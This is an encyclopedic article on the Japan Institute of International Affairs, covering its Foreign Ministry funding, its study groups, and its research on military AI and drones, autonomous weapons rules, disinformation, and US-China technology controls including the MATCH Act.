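# Japan Institute of International Affairs: research on AI, emerging technology and security

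## The institute, its ties to the Foreign Ministry and its turn to technology

The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA, 日本国際問題研究所) is a foreign-policy and security think tank in Tokyo. Former prime minister Shigeru Yoshida took the initiative in founding it in December 1959 and became its first chair. JIIA says it was founded to be Japan's central institution for the scientific study of international affairs. The founders modelled it partly on the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, better known as Chatham House. Legally, JIIA is a public interest incorporated foundation (公益財団法人), meaning a private non-profit under state supervision, not a government office.

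Most of the institute's work has little to do with computing. Its researchers study North Korean missiles, Chinese activity at sea, American and Russian politics, and Japan's territorial disputes, and its staff help run Japan's part in the worldwide monitoring of nuclear tests. Artificial intelligence is a minor topic, covered by one study group on advanced technology, a chapter or two of the yearly report, some conference sessions, and the Center for Disarmament, Science and Technology (CDAST), which took its present name in July 2019.

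Kenichiro Sasae, a retired diplomat, has headed JIIA since June 2018 as its *rijichō* (理事長), roughly "president". He still held the post in July 2026, according to JIIA's *第 7回 東京グローバル・ダイアログ 登壇予定者*, the speaker list for that month's Tokyo Global Dialogue, the institute's large public conference. Sasae joined the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 1974, ran its economic and Asian bureaus, and became vice-minister and then ambassador to the United States. He has chaired government expert panels on defence and on cybersecurity, and now chairs one on security and national power. JIIA's *役員名簿* (2018), a list of officers from the month Sasae took over, also shows people from business on the board, including a chairman from the trading house Sumitomo Corporation and vice-chairs from two of Japan's largest banks.

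### Grants, contracts and supervision

The ministry pays for much of JIIA's research through subsidies and commissioned work, though it does not own or run the institute. It also reviews the results of the projects it subsidises.

JIIA's largest subsidy from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan is for research on territory, sovereignty and history, not technology. The ministry's *補助金等の交付に係る情報（令和７年度上半期）*, a list of subsidies for the first half of fiscal 2025, puts it at 507,431,000 yen (about 3.5 million dollars). The money supports a five-year programme, from 2022 to 2026, and the ministry says its aim includes promoting understanding of Japan's position.

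Think tanks compete for a separate subsidy for research on diplomacy and security. The 2025 list has three grants of 84.4 million yen, five of about 40.1 million and five of about 9.1 million, sizes that fit the ministry's three classes of project. JIIA had one project in the top class and two in the middle class, according to its business report for fiscal 2024, *2024（令和 6）年度 事業報告及び付属明細書* (2025). At those rates, the three projects brought in about 165 million yen, a third of the sum for territory and history. The project that included the technology study group would account for some 40 million yen of that, less than 300,000 dollars, which the group shared with another group.

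These sums are not enough to calculate a share of JIIA's income. JIIA's *Organization & Executives* lists the institute's main sources of income as public and private research contracts, membership fees, publication revenues and special grants, but gives no figures.

JIIA's other financial tie to the ministry is contract work. The institute carried out 13 commissioned projects in fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026), according to its business report for that year, *2025（令和 7）年度 事業報告及び付属明細書* (2026). For the ministry, it has coordinated Japan's monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty since 2002, and it also serves as secretariat for an international panel on a world without nuclear weapons. Hiroshima Prefecture is also a client and commissions a yearly report on nuclear disarmament.

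The research subsidy is meant to strengthen Japan's diplomacy and advance its national interest by making Japanese institutes better at gathering and analysing information, publishing and proposing policy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金（総合事業）交付要綱* (2013) sets out this purpose in the rules for the middle tier of grants. A committee grades applicants on a five-step scale, from S ("extremely good", five points) to D ("extremely inadequate", one point), under the ministry's *２０２６年度外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 審査基準* (2025). The same committee evaluates projects while they run and again when they end, using the grantee's own performance report and, where necessary, the ministry's comments.

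JIIA's *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 補助事業実績報告書（最終版）* is its performance report on its economic security project for fiscal 2024. In it, the institute had to explain, among other things, whether it had presented Japan's views to the world in good time and so helped form international opinion, and whether it had identified the ministry's policy needs and made proposals to meet them.

### The study group on advanced technology

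A JIIA study group is a panel of outside academics and in-house fellows that meets over the life of a project. The study group on advanced technology was part of the economic security project for the group's last two years, and a few terms from that field recur throughout JIIA's work. Economic security means protecting a country's safety and independence by managing its supply chains, its technology and its dependence on trade. Strategic autonomy, the defensive side, means not depending on other countries for essential goods and technology. A country that buys all its drone batteries from a rival lacks it. Strategic indispensability means having goods or technology that other countries cannot do without, such as a chemical that every chip factory needs and only one country's firms make. Much of the technology involved, including AI, is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications.

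The group began in fiscal 2023 under another name, "new domain risks (space, information space, etc.)", as part of a different project on security risks in Asia and Oceania. According to JIIA's *2023（令和 5）年度 事業報告及び付属明細書* (2024), the institute interviewed ministry officials about their concerns just after winning the grant. The officials replied that "risk" was too broad a term in this field and asked for a narrower focus, so the group gave priority to cyberspace and outer space over other new risks, including AI. It planned to analyse how AI affects security and how it might be regulated or otherwise addressed. That year, however, the group's members and guests spoke mainly about information warfare in Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan, military use of commercial space services, and climate change as a security problem. Officials had also shown strong interest in disinformation, and the group invited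 a former employee of Taiwan's cybersecurity agency to speak on it.

On 1 July 2024 the group became "advanced technology and security" and moved into the economic security project. JIIA rearranged several groups at once, with the funder's approval, after participants complained of mismatches between the themes of the grants and the groups working under them. The rearrangement delayed the year's work in the project that the group left. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the technology group, which did not meet until the autumn.

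Its first meeting, on 9 October, was a closed session to plan the year. On 3 December it met jointly with the economic security group to hear Tom Keatinge, director of the Centre for Finance and Security at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. He discussed sanctions on Russia and China and their connection with advanced technology, particularly cybersecurity and financial technology; 64 people attended. On 28 February 2025, Benjamin Schmitt of the University of Pennsylvania spoke about undersea infrastructure, especially cables. At the last session, on 25 March, Hanhee Paik, the head of IBM Quantum Japan, spoke about quantum technology and economic security.

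JIIA broke down the attendance at the last two. Of the 41 people at the quantum session, 37 were observers: 26 from the ministry, six from Japanese diplomatic missions abroad, one from the Cabinet Secretariat, one from another study group and three from JIIA itself. The session on cables drew 38, including 14 from the ministry and 13 from the missions. Such meetings are more like briefings for diplomats, with a handful of academics present, than research seminars.

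None of the group's four meetings was about AI. JIIA nevertheless reported in its self-assessment that the project had gained new knowledge of AI, along with financial and quantum technology. That knowledge came from elsewhere, chiefly a small session on AI and drones at the Tokyo Global Dialogue in January 2025 and a chapter of the yearly report. The group's four meetings also seem few compared with the 83 that JIIA's study groups and similar panels held that year.

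JIIA credited a varied set of publications to the project, including a commentary on tariffs against Chinese electric cars, an issue of the journal *Kokusai Mondai* ("International Affairs") about India, and English essays on women in peace and security and on Japan's "lost decades". The list has no separate paper on cables or quantum technology. Its main publication on technology is *Strategic Outlook 2025*, the renamed successor to the *Strategic Annual Report* that JIIA had published for five years. The new format gave more room to forecasts and policy recommendations and less to describing the previous year. Of the 14 chapters, one concerned AI and unmanned systems, one disinformation and one economic security. JIIA's own research fellows write the chapters, so the project's published work on AI comes mostly from them and is only loosely connected to the study group's meetings.

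For fiscal 2025, JIIA planned to bring in companies working on quantum technology, AI, drones and next-generation communications. It is hard to tell what came of the plan, because JIIA lists the group among nine that finished their three-year terms and compiled their results, but gives no dates, speakers or topics. The fiscal 2025 business report is about ten pages long, down from more than 280 the year before, and contains no mention of AI.

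JIIA won five of the ministry's research grants for work from fiscal 2026, following its grants of 2023 to 2025. The ministry had planned to support eleven projects in that round, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金（2026（令和８）年度開始事業）に係る公募予定情報*, so JIIA may have won nearly half. One theme on offer suits the old technology group well. The ministry's *事業テーマ詳細* lists, under new security threats, research on how major and emerging powers handle AI and other critical technologies in their foreign and security policies, and it expressly includes AI governance. JIIA's business report does not name the five projects, so it does not show whether any of them took up that theme.

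### The JIIA Platform

Since October 2024 JIIA has had a second line of work that companies pay for, the JIIA Platform. It brings together experts, business people and government officials, and aims to draw up a "national strategy" for Japan within three years. Its business year runs from October to September, so its first term ends in September 2027.

The Platform has three fields: diplomacy and security; national power, the economy and security; and society and governance. Technology is not one of them, though it could fall under the second. The Platform's panels met nine times in the six months to March 2025 and 30 times in the following fiscal year, many more meetings than the technology group ever had. JIIA and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* also ran a wide-ranging opinion poll as groundwork for the strategy, and the newspaper published the results in March 2026. A "Diplomatic Academy"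 taught 25 people, mostly from companies, between July and September 2025.

Private money also pays for the Center for Global Outreach, which JIIA opened in October 2025 to publish Japanese views abroad, mainly in English. Its head is Takio Yamada, a former ambassador to Vietnam. At the time of the business report, he was also ambassador for the Asia Zero Emission Community, a regional climate initiative. In its first six months, the center published 33 interview videos, which drew a modest 6,457 views in total.

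### How independent is the research?

Critics commonly object that think tanks that depend on ministry money repeat the ministry's own views back to it. Officials choose the themes, sit in on the meetings and comment on the results, and researchers who hope for the next grant have reason to avoid conclusions that would embarrass those officials. Retired diplomats in senior posts bring the think tanks even closer to the ministry.

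JIIA's records support part of this. Officials narrowed the technology group's agenda in 2023, and a year later JIIA needed its funder's consent to move the group. JIIA also acknowledged that it had held a public webinar in fiscal 2023 because the ministry asked for it, and promised to act more on its own initiative in future. In the performance report, an institute gets credit for presenting Japan's case well, but none of the questions cover whether it criticised Japanese policy.

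There is less evidence that the ministry dictates conclusions. Applicants for the 2026 grants may choose among the ministry's suggested questions and add their own. The ministry also funds a rival think tank, the Nakasone Peace Institute, whose *2025年度(令和 7年度)事業報告* lists three projects under the same subsidy, including one on risks in the information space. JIIA has also bluntly criticised Japan's main ally. Its business report for fiscal 2024 said that President Trump's tariff policy lacked economic rationality, when Tokyo badly needed good relations with Washington. But criticism of a foreign government is weak evidence of independence. Criticism of the ministry itself, on AI or anything else, would be stronger evidence.

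The argument for JIIA's ties to the ministry is that they give its researchers access to officials. Foreign policy research is of little use if nobody in government reads it, and JIIA can have a quantum computing specialist speak to 26 ministry officials. The ties also help with track-two dialogue, meaning policy talks among people who do not hold office ("track 1.5" when officials also attend). Foreign participants have more reason to attend if they expect the ministry to hear what they say. JIIA counted 105 regular consultations and similar exchanges with foreign think tanks in fiscal 2024, and it held a track 1.5 security dialogue with Germany in November of that year.

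JIIA told the ministry that officials had highly praised its recommendations, though a grantee would be expected to say so. In its account of the security-risk project for fiscal 2024, however, JIIA complained that officials who observed its study groups had no set way of giving feedback, apart from messages through personal acquaintances, and compared the result to scratching an itch through a shoe. On this evidence, the ministry's influence over JIIA's choice of subjects is better documented than the research's influence on policy.

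Money from companies makes JIIA less dependent on the ministry but also brings in other interests. For example, in August 2024, before the Platform existed, IBM Japan and JIIA jointly held a closed symposium on information security. The speakers included Akira Amari and Takayuki Kobayashi, two leading figures in the ruling party's work on economic security. Seven months later, the technology group's only speaker on quantum technology came from IBM, which sells quantum computers.

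## AI in war, autonomous weapons and information operations

Three research fellows wrote much of what JIIA has published on AI and security. Yuichi Yoshida has written about drones, Umi Ariga about rules for military AI, and Kyoko Kuwahara about disinformation. JIIA's Center for Disarmament, Science and Technology (CDAST) has added little on AI.

### Drones and AI in *Strategic Outlook 2025*

Yoshida (2025) argues in *The Impact of the Development and Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of JIIA's yearly report, that drones and AI can give countries with small budgets new military power. In Ukraine, soldiers have adapted commercial drones for reconnaissance and attack and combined them with AI support systems. The Houthis in Yemen have also used unmanned systems effectively. Governments in Southeast Asia and Africa are interested in the technology, and Yoshida expects more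 of them to consider it for border control, counter-terrorism and policing as well as for war. The risk of abuse is higher where soldiers also do police work, because an authoritarian government could use the same equipment against its own population.

Yoshida also describes a drone race between the United States and China, driven by the prospect of a war over Taiwan. American forces would fight far from home, so they want advanced long-range drones. China is close to Taiwan and wants large numbers of affordable short- and medium-range drones. Much of the competition is now over autonomy, including swarms, in which many drones coordinate on their own. Yoshida judges that China leads in hardware and the United States leads in software, where China is trying to catch up. The United States also plans an AI-driven network called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which would connect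 scattered sensors and weapons so that its forces could find and strike targets faster than an enemy.

The evidence for all this is thin. Yoshida gives examples from current wars but no figures, and cites no documents. This partly reflects the format of JIIA's *Strategic Outlook 2025* (2025), which the institute's president, Sasae, describes in the preface as "food for thought".

The lack of sources matters most for Gaza. Yoshida writes that Israel has reportedly used automated systems that both recognise and attack targets. Fifteen months later, another JIIA commentary, Ariga's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), described AI's role in Ukraine and Gaza more modestly, as help with cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and decisions. The difference is large because a system that only supports decisions leaves a person to choose whether to fire.

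Yoshida's contrast between expensive American drones and cheap Chinese ones also looks too simple now. Analysts at the Japanese Defence Ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) think it highly likely that China is starting to mass-produce a new stealth drone. They infer this partly from China's habit of displaying only equipment in active service, so it is not certain. Yoshida's point about Chinese software has held up better. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022. The researchers found that the Chinese military was prototyping AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets.

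Yoshida's most concrete recommendation for Japan is to write doctrine for using drones and defending against them. The doctrine should cover remote islands, critical infrastructure and a conflict over Taiwan, and Japan should coordinate its plans with the United States and Taiwan. Yoshida also recommends that Japan review its rules of engagement and its Radio Act, which limits the performance of drones and the output of counter-drone systems. Repeated drone flights into Japanese naval bases had already worried the Americans. Yoshida wants Japan to develop unmanned systems jointly with allies, contributing its strengths in sensors and durable materials. He also wants Japan to promote privacy and accountability when it helps poorer countries build AI infrastructure, using the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's set of voluntary rules for advanced AI.

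Japan has since moved in much the same direction. By June 2025 the Defence Ministry had set up a 30-member team on drone and AI warfare, according to Army Recognition's *Japan creates defense team to develop combat drone and artificial intelligence warfare*. That December, the ministry's study of the war in Ukraine, *New Ways of Warfare and Emerging Challenges* (2025), listed the mass use of unmanned systems first among its themes. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government made mass deployment one of two priorities for its new security strategies, according to *Lessons for Japan from Russia's war in Ukraine*, a 2026 Institute of Geoeconomics article whose author is also named Yuichi Yoshida. In August 2026 the cabinet adopted a 598-page defence paper that called for Japan to adapt to drones and AI, according to OODA Loop's *Japan says combat drones key to adapting to new warfare*. Officials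 drew these lessons directly from Ukraine, so the steps are weak evidence that anyone acted on the JIIA chapter.

Yoshida says little about whether Japan's armed forces could carry out the plan. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, calls their progress with AI "modest and incremental". The forces are short of recruits, especially computing specialists, their AI units are small, and a cautious bureaucracy resists new procedures. Hinata-Yamaguchi expects Japan to need time even to make its systems compatible with JADC2, and close joint operations with American drones would be difficult until it does. Hinata-Yamaguchi also warns that armed clashes could start more easily if AI lets every side in East Asia act faster, a danger Yoshida does not discuss.

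### What CDAST works on

In its fiscal 2024 report, JIIA gave its clearest reason for combining disarmament and technology in one center. It wrote that arms control was in trouble, with Russian nuclear threats, a Chinese build-up and stalled treaties, while AI, quantum technology, cyberspace and outer space were increasingly affecting security.

The center's projects that year still mostly dealt with nuclear issues, including the ministry's contracts for test-ban monitoring and the panel on a world without nuclear weapons. It also surveyed how North Korea and other countries procure military goods. Emerging weapons came up in one lecture of its course on disarmament and non-proliferation.

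The institute's page *JIIA's CDAST* lists 15 publications and events from June 2025 to December 2026. Eleven concern nuclear weapons or nuclear security, including several on French deterrence, and two concern economic pressure on Japan. Only one, *AI-enabled Crisis Computing* from October 2025, has AI in its title.

JIIA's separate *Science and Technology* list has 15 items from May 2020 to May 2026. The closest to a CDAST paper on AI and nuclear weapons is *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Deterrence Relationship*, which Hirofumi Tosaki, a senior fellow at the center, published in April 2021. Ariga's commentary is the only item on this list whose title mentions AI, and JIIA does not label it as CDAST work. No title on either list mentions autonomous weapons.

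The institute as a whole was slow to take up the subject. None of 20 security titles that JIIA listed from April 2022 to June 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, mentions AI.

JIIA published a more recent essay on AI, *Why AI Will Break Today's Security — And How to Stop It*, on 24 November 2026. It appears on JIIA's *Security* page. Its guest author, Koji Fusa, is co-founder and chief executive of GVE, a technology company. The essay is part of *Japan's Voices*, a series from JIIA's Center for Global Outreach. Neither CDAST nor a study group produced it.

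### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

The term "lethal autonomous weapon" usually refers to a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have debated such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but, as Ariga notes, still have not agreed on a definition or on limits.

Japan says it does not intend to develop or deploy lethal autonomous weapons. The Defence Ministry's guideline of June 2025 stresses keeping a human "in" or "on" the loop, as Hinata-Yamaguchi explains. A person "in" the loop approves an attack, while a person "on" the loop supervises the system and can intervene. The ministry confirmed the principle in November 2026 with a new AI vision, under which "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". It also plans to use more AI for radar and satellite analysis, cyber defence and logistics,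 according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). Yoshida's chapter is consistent with this policy. It calls for international rules and raises concerns about human control, but does not propose a ban.

Ariga's March 2026 commentary is JIIA's most substantial argument on the subject. Ariga thinks two groups of governments are not addressing each other's arguments. One group wants to deploy AI as fast as possible. The clearest case is the 2026 AI strategy of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), which calls for new commercial models to be in operational use within 30 days of public release. The other group wants legal checks, testing and shared rules before deployment.

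The second group is losing support. Its main forum outside the UN is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final declaration, down from more than 60 at each of the two previous meetings. The United States and China did not sign. Ariga compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state fears that limits on its own weapons will help a rival that accepts none.

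Ariga proposes that middle powers work through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors. The United States needs its allies' minerals, chip factories and manufacturing equipment, so allies could make access to shared computing power or joint projects depend on common safety standards. These could include testing by people who try to make a system fail, records of how it was built and reports of incidents. Allies could also agree on how to check data, since one partner's bad data can corrupt a model that everyone uses. Ariga also suggests joint training and talks among companies. These safeguards would have an advantage over a treaty because they would take effect before an army has bought a system and built its plans around it.

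Allies may have less leverage than Ariga believes. To use it, they would have to risk a dispute with the country that protects them, and Ariga does not explain why they would. Allies that bought the F-35 fighter, Ariga's own example, still rely on American software, data and logistics to keep it ready for combat. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* is more pessimistic, arguing that the available choices only change how dependent middle powers are. Even a country that builds its own military AI needs foreign chips, models and cloud services. The Defence Ministry plans to avoid relying on one vendor while staying interoperable with allies, but using several American vendors would still leave Japan dependent on the United States.

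Ariga also draws on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous targeting and mass surveillance. The US government banned the company's products, but American forces used Claude during strikes on Iran. Ariga takes this to show how much the Pentagon depends on private suppliers and how much influence they might have. But the dispute can equally support the conclusion that suppliers have little influence. If the company that makes a model cannot control how an army uses it, a foreign government that supplies chips or equipment may have even less control.

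Other researchers also look to middle powers. Horowitz, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, writes that they face a choice between leading the discussion and accepting a future without guardrails. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the A Coruña summit ended with no sign of another in 2027. It recommends that any future summit focus on concrete safeguards instead of declarations, which is close to Ariga's view. Ariga's distinctive contribution is the proposal to use Pax Silica. Ariga discusses Japan very little, mentioning its processing and chip-design capabilities once and making no recommendations specific to Tokyo.

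Ariga writes only a few sentences about AI in nuclear command. Citing the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Ariga warns that AI in these systems could make small miscalculations more dangerous, so even modest confidence-building measures would help. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in 2025, and Ariga thought talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might take it further. Hinata-Yamaguchi cites a Soviet warning system's false report of an American missile attack in September 1983 as a reason for concern. CDAST has the nuclear expertise to develop the point, but its commentary on the NPT review conference in May 2026 was about preserving the moratorium on nuclear tests.

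### Disinformation and information defence

Kuwahara began working on information operations before JIIA's other fellows began writing about military AI, and has often published through other institutes. AI is one part of that work. In *「人間の認知」をめぐる介入戦略*, a report for a University of Tokyo research group, Kuwahara (2021) argued that AI and communications technology had extended the battlefield to human cognition. The report focused on China, whose military pursues what it calls "intelligentised warfare" (智能化戦争), which combines automation, big data and AI and extends beyond physical combat to information, public opinion and society.

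Governments later faced the more specific problem that generative AI can produce convincing fake text, images and video. At a summit in April 2024, Japan and the United States agreed to cooperate on authenticating official content and identifying material that AI had made or altered (Kuwahara 2024, *偽情報対策における日米協力の展望と課題*).

The second Trump administration then shut down or cut back organisations that countered disinformation, and its National Security Strategy emphasised free speech and no longer treated foreign information manipulation as a core threat. According to Kuwahara's *トランプ2.0の国家安全保障戦略から読み解く偽情報対策の大転換と今後の展望* (2026), Japan was expanding its own efforts at the same time. Japan therefore has to plan for a threat that its main ally now treats as less important.

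Kuwahara and the Japanese government broadly agree that information warfare is a serious threat. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic Bluebook 2025* (2025) calls it "a constant occurrence". But Kuwahara (2025), writing for Canada's Macdonald-Laurier Institute, criticised the government for concentrating heavily on foreign campaigns. The government had also strengthened "debunking", or correcting false claims after they spread.

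JIIA recommends putting more effort into "prebunking", which means preparing people for false claims before they meet them. *Conventional disinformation countermeasures in Western countries likely to be re-evaluated* (2025), the disinformation chapter of JIIA's *Strategic Outlook 2025*, suggests starting with natural disasters. Japan has many of them, so researchers can study how rumours spread in past cases and use the patterns to prepare for the next earthquake or election. The chapter claims that this will work better than debunking in the age of generative AI. That is plausible for rumours that recur in similar forms, but prebunking is less useful against a fake video about an unforeseen event.

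Japanese practice had not changed much by mid-2026. Kengo Ushiwaka, a researcher at NIDS, wrote in July that the government still seemed to concentrate on fact-checking after disinformation spread, and did not yet have a firmly established system for responding as a whole. A law passed in May had created a National Intelligence Council and a National Intelligence Bureau, which Ushiwaka called an institutional step forward.

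On 27 November 2026 JIIA published *Strategic Autonomy with Interoperability: Lessons for Building Japan's Domestic Information Defence Capacity*, a report by Kuwahara and Ofer Fridman, a senior lecturer at King's College London. The title applies "strategic autonomy", a term from economic security, to information, meaning that Japan should have its own defences that can also work with those of its partners. The American retreat that Kuwahara described in January is a strong argument for autonomy. Interoperability may be harder to achieve. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Japan-Europe cooperation against foreign information manipulation and interference* says joint operations between Japan and Europe are likely to remain selective, because Europeans worry mainly about Russia and Japan about China, and their laws and intelligence cultures differ. AI does not appear in the title of Kuwahara and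 Fridman's report or in the subject labels JIIA gave it.

AI is more central to JIIA's *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026), published a month earlier. Its subtitle warns of official communications that "may fail to reach generative AI". Chatbots answer from the text they learned from or can look up. If Japan's statements are missing from that material and a rival's are plentiful, users may get the rival's account even if nobody has faked anything. In fiscal 2024, JIIA's study group on China and maritime order had discussed a related problem, that generative AI in China refused some questions for political reasons and gave political answers to others.

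This problem needs a different response from deepfakes. The government's draft AI plan of mid-2026 supports technology to detect AI-generated disinformation, according to Computer Weekly, but detection does not help a chatbot find official statements it has missed. Publishing more material in forms that AI systems can read would help. This would also resemble the methods of foreign propagandists who write for chatbots, so the government would need to disclose which texts are its own.

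## Technology competition with China and pressure from the United States

JIIA's work on technology competition with China is mostly about chips, minerals and export law, and AI appears mainly as a reason they matter. The principal author of this work is Yoshiaki Takayama, a research fellow at CDAST. His JIIA profile page lists comments since November 2018 on subjects such as American controls on emerging technologies, Japan's export licensing for South Korea and export controls on Russia. His *Semiconductor Supply Chains in the Era of Great Power Competition* (2021) described how rivalry between the United States and China was calling into question the economic interdependence that had grown since the 1990s.

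The June 2024 issue of JIIA's journal *Kokusai Mondai* was about geoeconomics, the use of economic power for political ends. The institute also briefs officials. At a meeting between Japan and the Philippines, it explained how emerging technologies affect growth and security and how the two countries' controls on them differ, according to *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

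### Takayama's forecast for 2026

The introduction to JIIA's *Strategic Outlook 2026* is about strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability. The seventh chapter, dated 12 December 2025, applies these ideas to trade and technology. Takayama's *Economic Security* treats American tariffs, AI promotion and technology controls as parts of one policy. Tariffs give companies a reason to move their supply chains, while the Trump administration's AI Action Plan combines support for American AI with technology controls. Both the tariffs and the plan are meant to make supply chains more resilient and bring manufacturing back to the United States.

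Allies find this policy hard to interpret. Washington has raised tariffs on friendly countries and prefers to bargain with them one at a time. US officials have shown little enthusiasm for the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls, or for the technology council that the United States and the European Union set up in 2021. Washington instead launched Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that Ariga later proposed using for military AI standards.

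China wants to depend less on other economies and make them depend more on China, so that it can resist economic pressure and apply its own. Its strength is in mining and refining raw materials. When Beijing announced tighter controls on rare earths in 2025, the United States made concessions, including a pause in planned tariff increases. But China does not yet control whole supply chains in advanced industries, and Takayama expects it to keep working towards self-sufficiency.

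Takayama expects the Trump administration to hesitate to confront China on everything over the next three years, because it wants a strong economy for the elections of 2026 and 2028, but to keep trying to stop China from making the most advanced chips. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* gives an example of this hesitation. After China tightened its rare earth controls in April and October 2025, the United States allowed conditional exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and China suspended its stricter controls until November 2026.

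The forecast focuses on the White House and does not discuss Congress, where, four months later, members introduced the bill that now threatens Japan's toolmakers.

The chapter also describes Japan's exposure only in general terms. It warns about single points of failure (suppliers whose loss would stop a whole supply chain) and "supply chain poisoning", in which someone hides a backdoor or an explosive in a product before it reaches the buyer. It does not list the materials Japan buys from China or say how long stocks would last.

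Takayama makes three sets of recommendations. Japan should train many more engineers, at technical colleges and technical high schools as well as leading universities, so that new technology spreads beyond a few laboratories. It should help build an economic order that values safety and reliability as well as profit, and that has the support of law and public consent. It should also work with a changing set of partners. Japan, the United States and South Korea have already agreed on an early warning mechanism for supply chains, and Takayama wants them to put it into practice and set up similar ones with partners in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Partners should also set up ways to share scarce materials in a crisis.

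The advice on engineers is the least fashionable of these recommendations and perhaps the soundest, since it would help Japan whatever the United States and China do. Early warning costs little, but it only gives companies time to look for other suppliers. If there are none, companies need stockpiles. Takayama does not say who would pay for them or which partner would go without supplies first in a shortage.

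### Conflicting American and Chinese laws

In June 2026, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Takayama 2026) examined how a company in a third country may be unable to obey American and Chinese law at the same time. In the case it discussed, the United States had sanctioned five Chinese refiners for dealing in Iranian oil, and on 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry prohibited anyone from recognising, enforcing or complying with those sanctions. This was apparently the first full use of rules that China adopted in January 2021 to resist foreign laws applied outside their own territory.

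If a bank refuses a payment or a shipping company refuses a cargo because of the American sanctions, the refiner can now sue it in a Chinese court. But a bank that makes the payment risks losing access to the American financial system. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed three days later that Washington would penalise foreign companies that ignored its sanctions. China's rules allow companies to apply for exemptions, so they may not always have to choose between the two countries' rules.

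Takayama writes that the five refiners matter little to world trade and that few companies had faced enforcement under China's earlier law against foreign sanctions, but the legal risk is real. In 2024 Chinese companies sued European ones that had stopped payments because of American sanctions. The European companies resumed paying after the US Treasury issued licences. In April 2026 China also banned exports of dual-use goods to seven European companies, and the ban covers foreign firms that pass on goods of Chinese origin.

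Takayama recommends that companies use contract clauses that release either side from obligations that would break an applicable law, check more closely who owns their business partners, and review pending orders, technology transfers and after-sales service. He also advises them to trace where their goods and software come from, because both the United States and China restrict re-exports. For governments, Takayama suggests considering trade insurance for companies caught between the two countries, and countermeasures against states that impose secondary sanctions. Such countermeasures would be awkward for Tokyo because the United States is the state most likely to impose those sanctions on Japanese companies.

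### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would restrict exports of certain chipmaking equipment and its components. American toolmakers already face limits on sales to China. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells export-control software, the bill would extend controls to older generations of equipment and press allies to adopt the same rules.

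The bill would give Japan, the Netherlands and other named allies a deadline to adopt restrictions equivalent to the American ones. The original House text and the Senate version set the deadline at 150 days after enactment. The House committee's version allows 240 days, plus one waiver of up to 60 days, according to TIMEWELL. If a country missed the deadline, the US Department of Commerce would have to extend American controls to equipment from that country. *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the comparison between allied and American restrictions would cover servicing as well as exports. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could gradually disable machines that a Chinese factory already owns.

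Japanese companies would first have to check each machine and component against the Japanese and American control lists, and each Chinese customer against the bill's definition of a covered facility and the US list of restricted entities. TIMEWELL points out that these regulatory labels do not imply that a customer or supplier has done anything wrong.

Japan already controls exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and in January 2025 it proposed tighter rules on testing and measuring equipment, design software and materials, according to *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Matching the American rules could still be difficult. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* notes that American engineers may not help advanced chip factories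 in China, while Japan places no such restriction on its engineers living abroad. Japan's industry ministry arranges limits on re-exports case by case, through agreements it has no power to enforce. If Washington insisted that Japan match its rules in these areas, Japan might need new legislation, and 150 days is very little time to pass it.

The MATCH Act was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, but neither chamber had passed it by July. Its prospects improved in November, when supporters linked it to the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that this made the act much more likely to be adopted soon, and that the government's priority was to have it removed from the defence bill.

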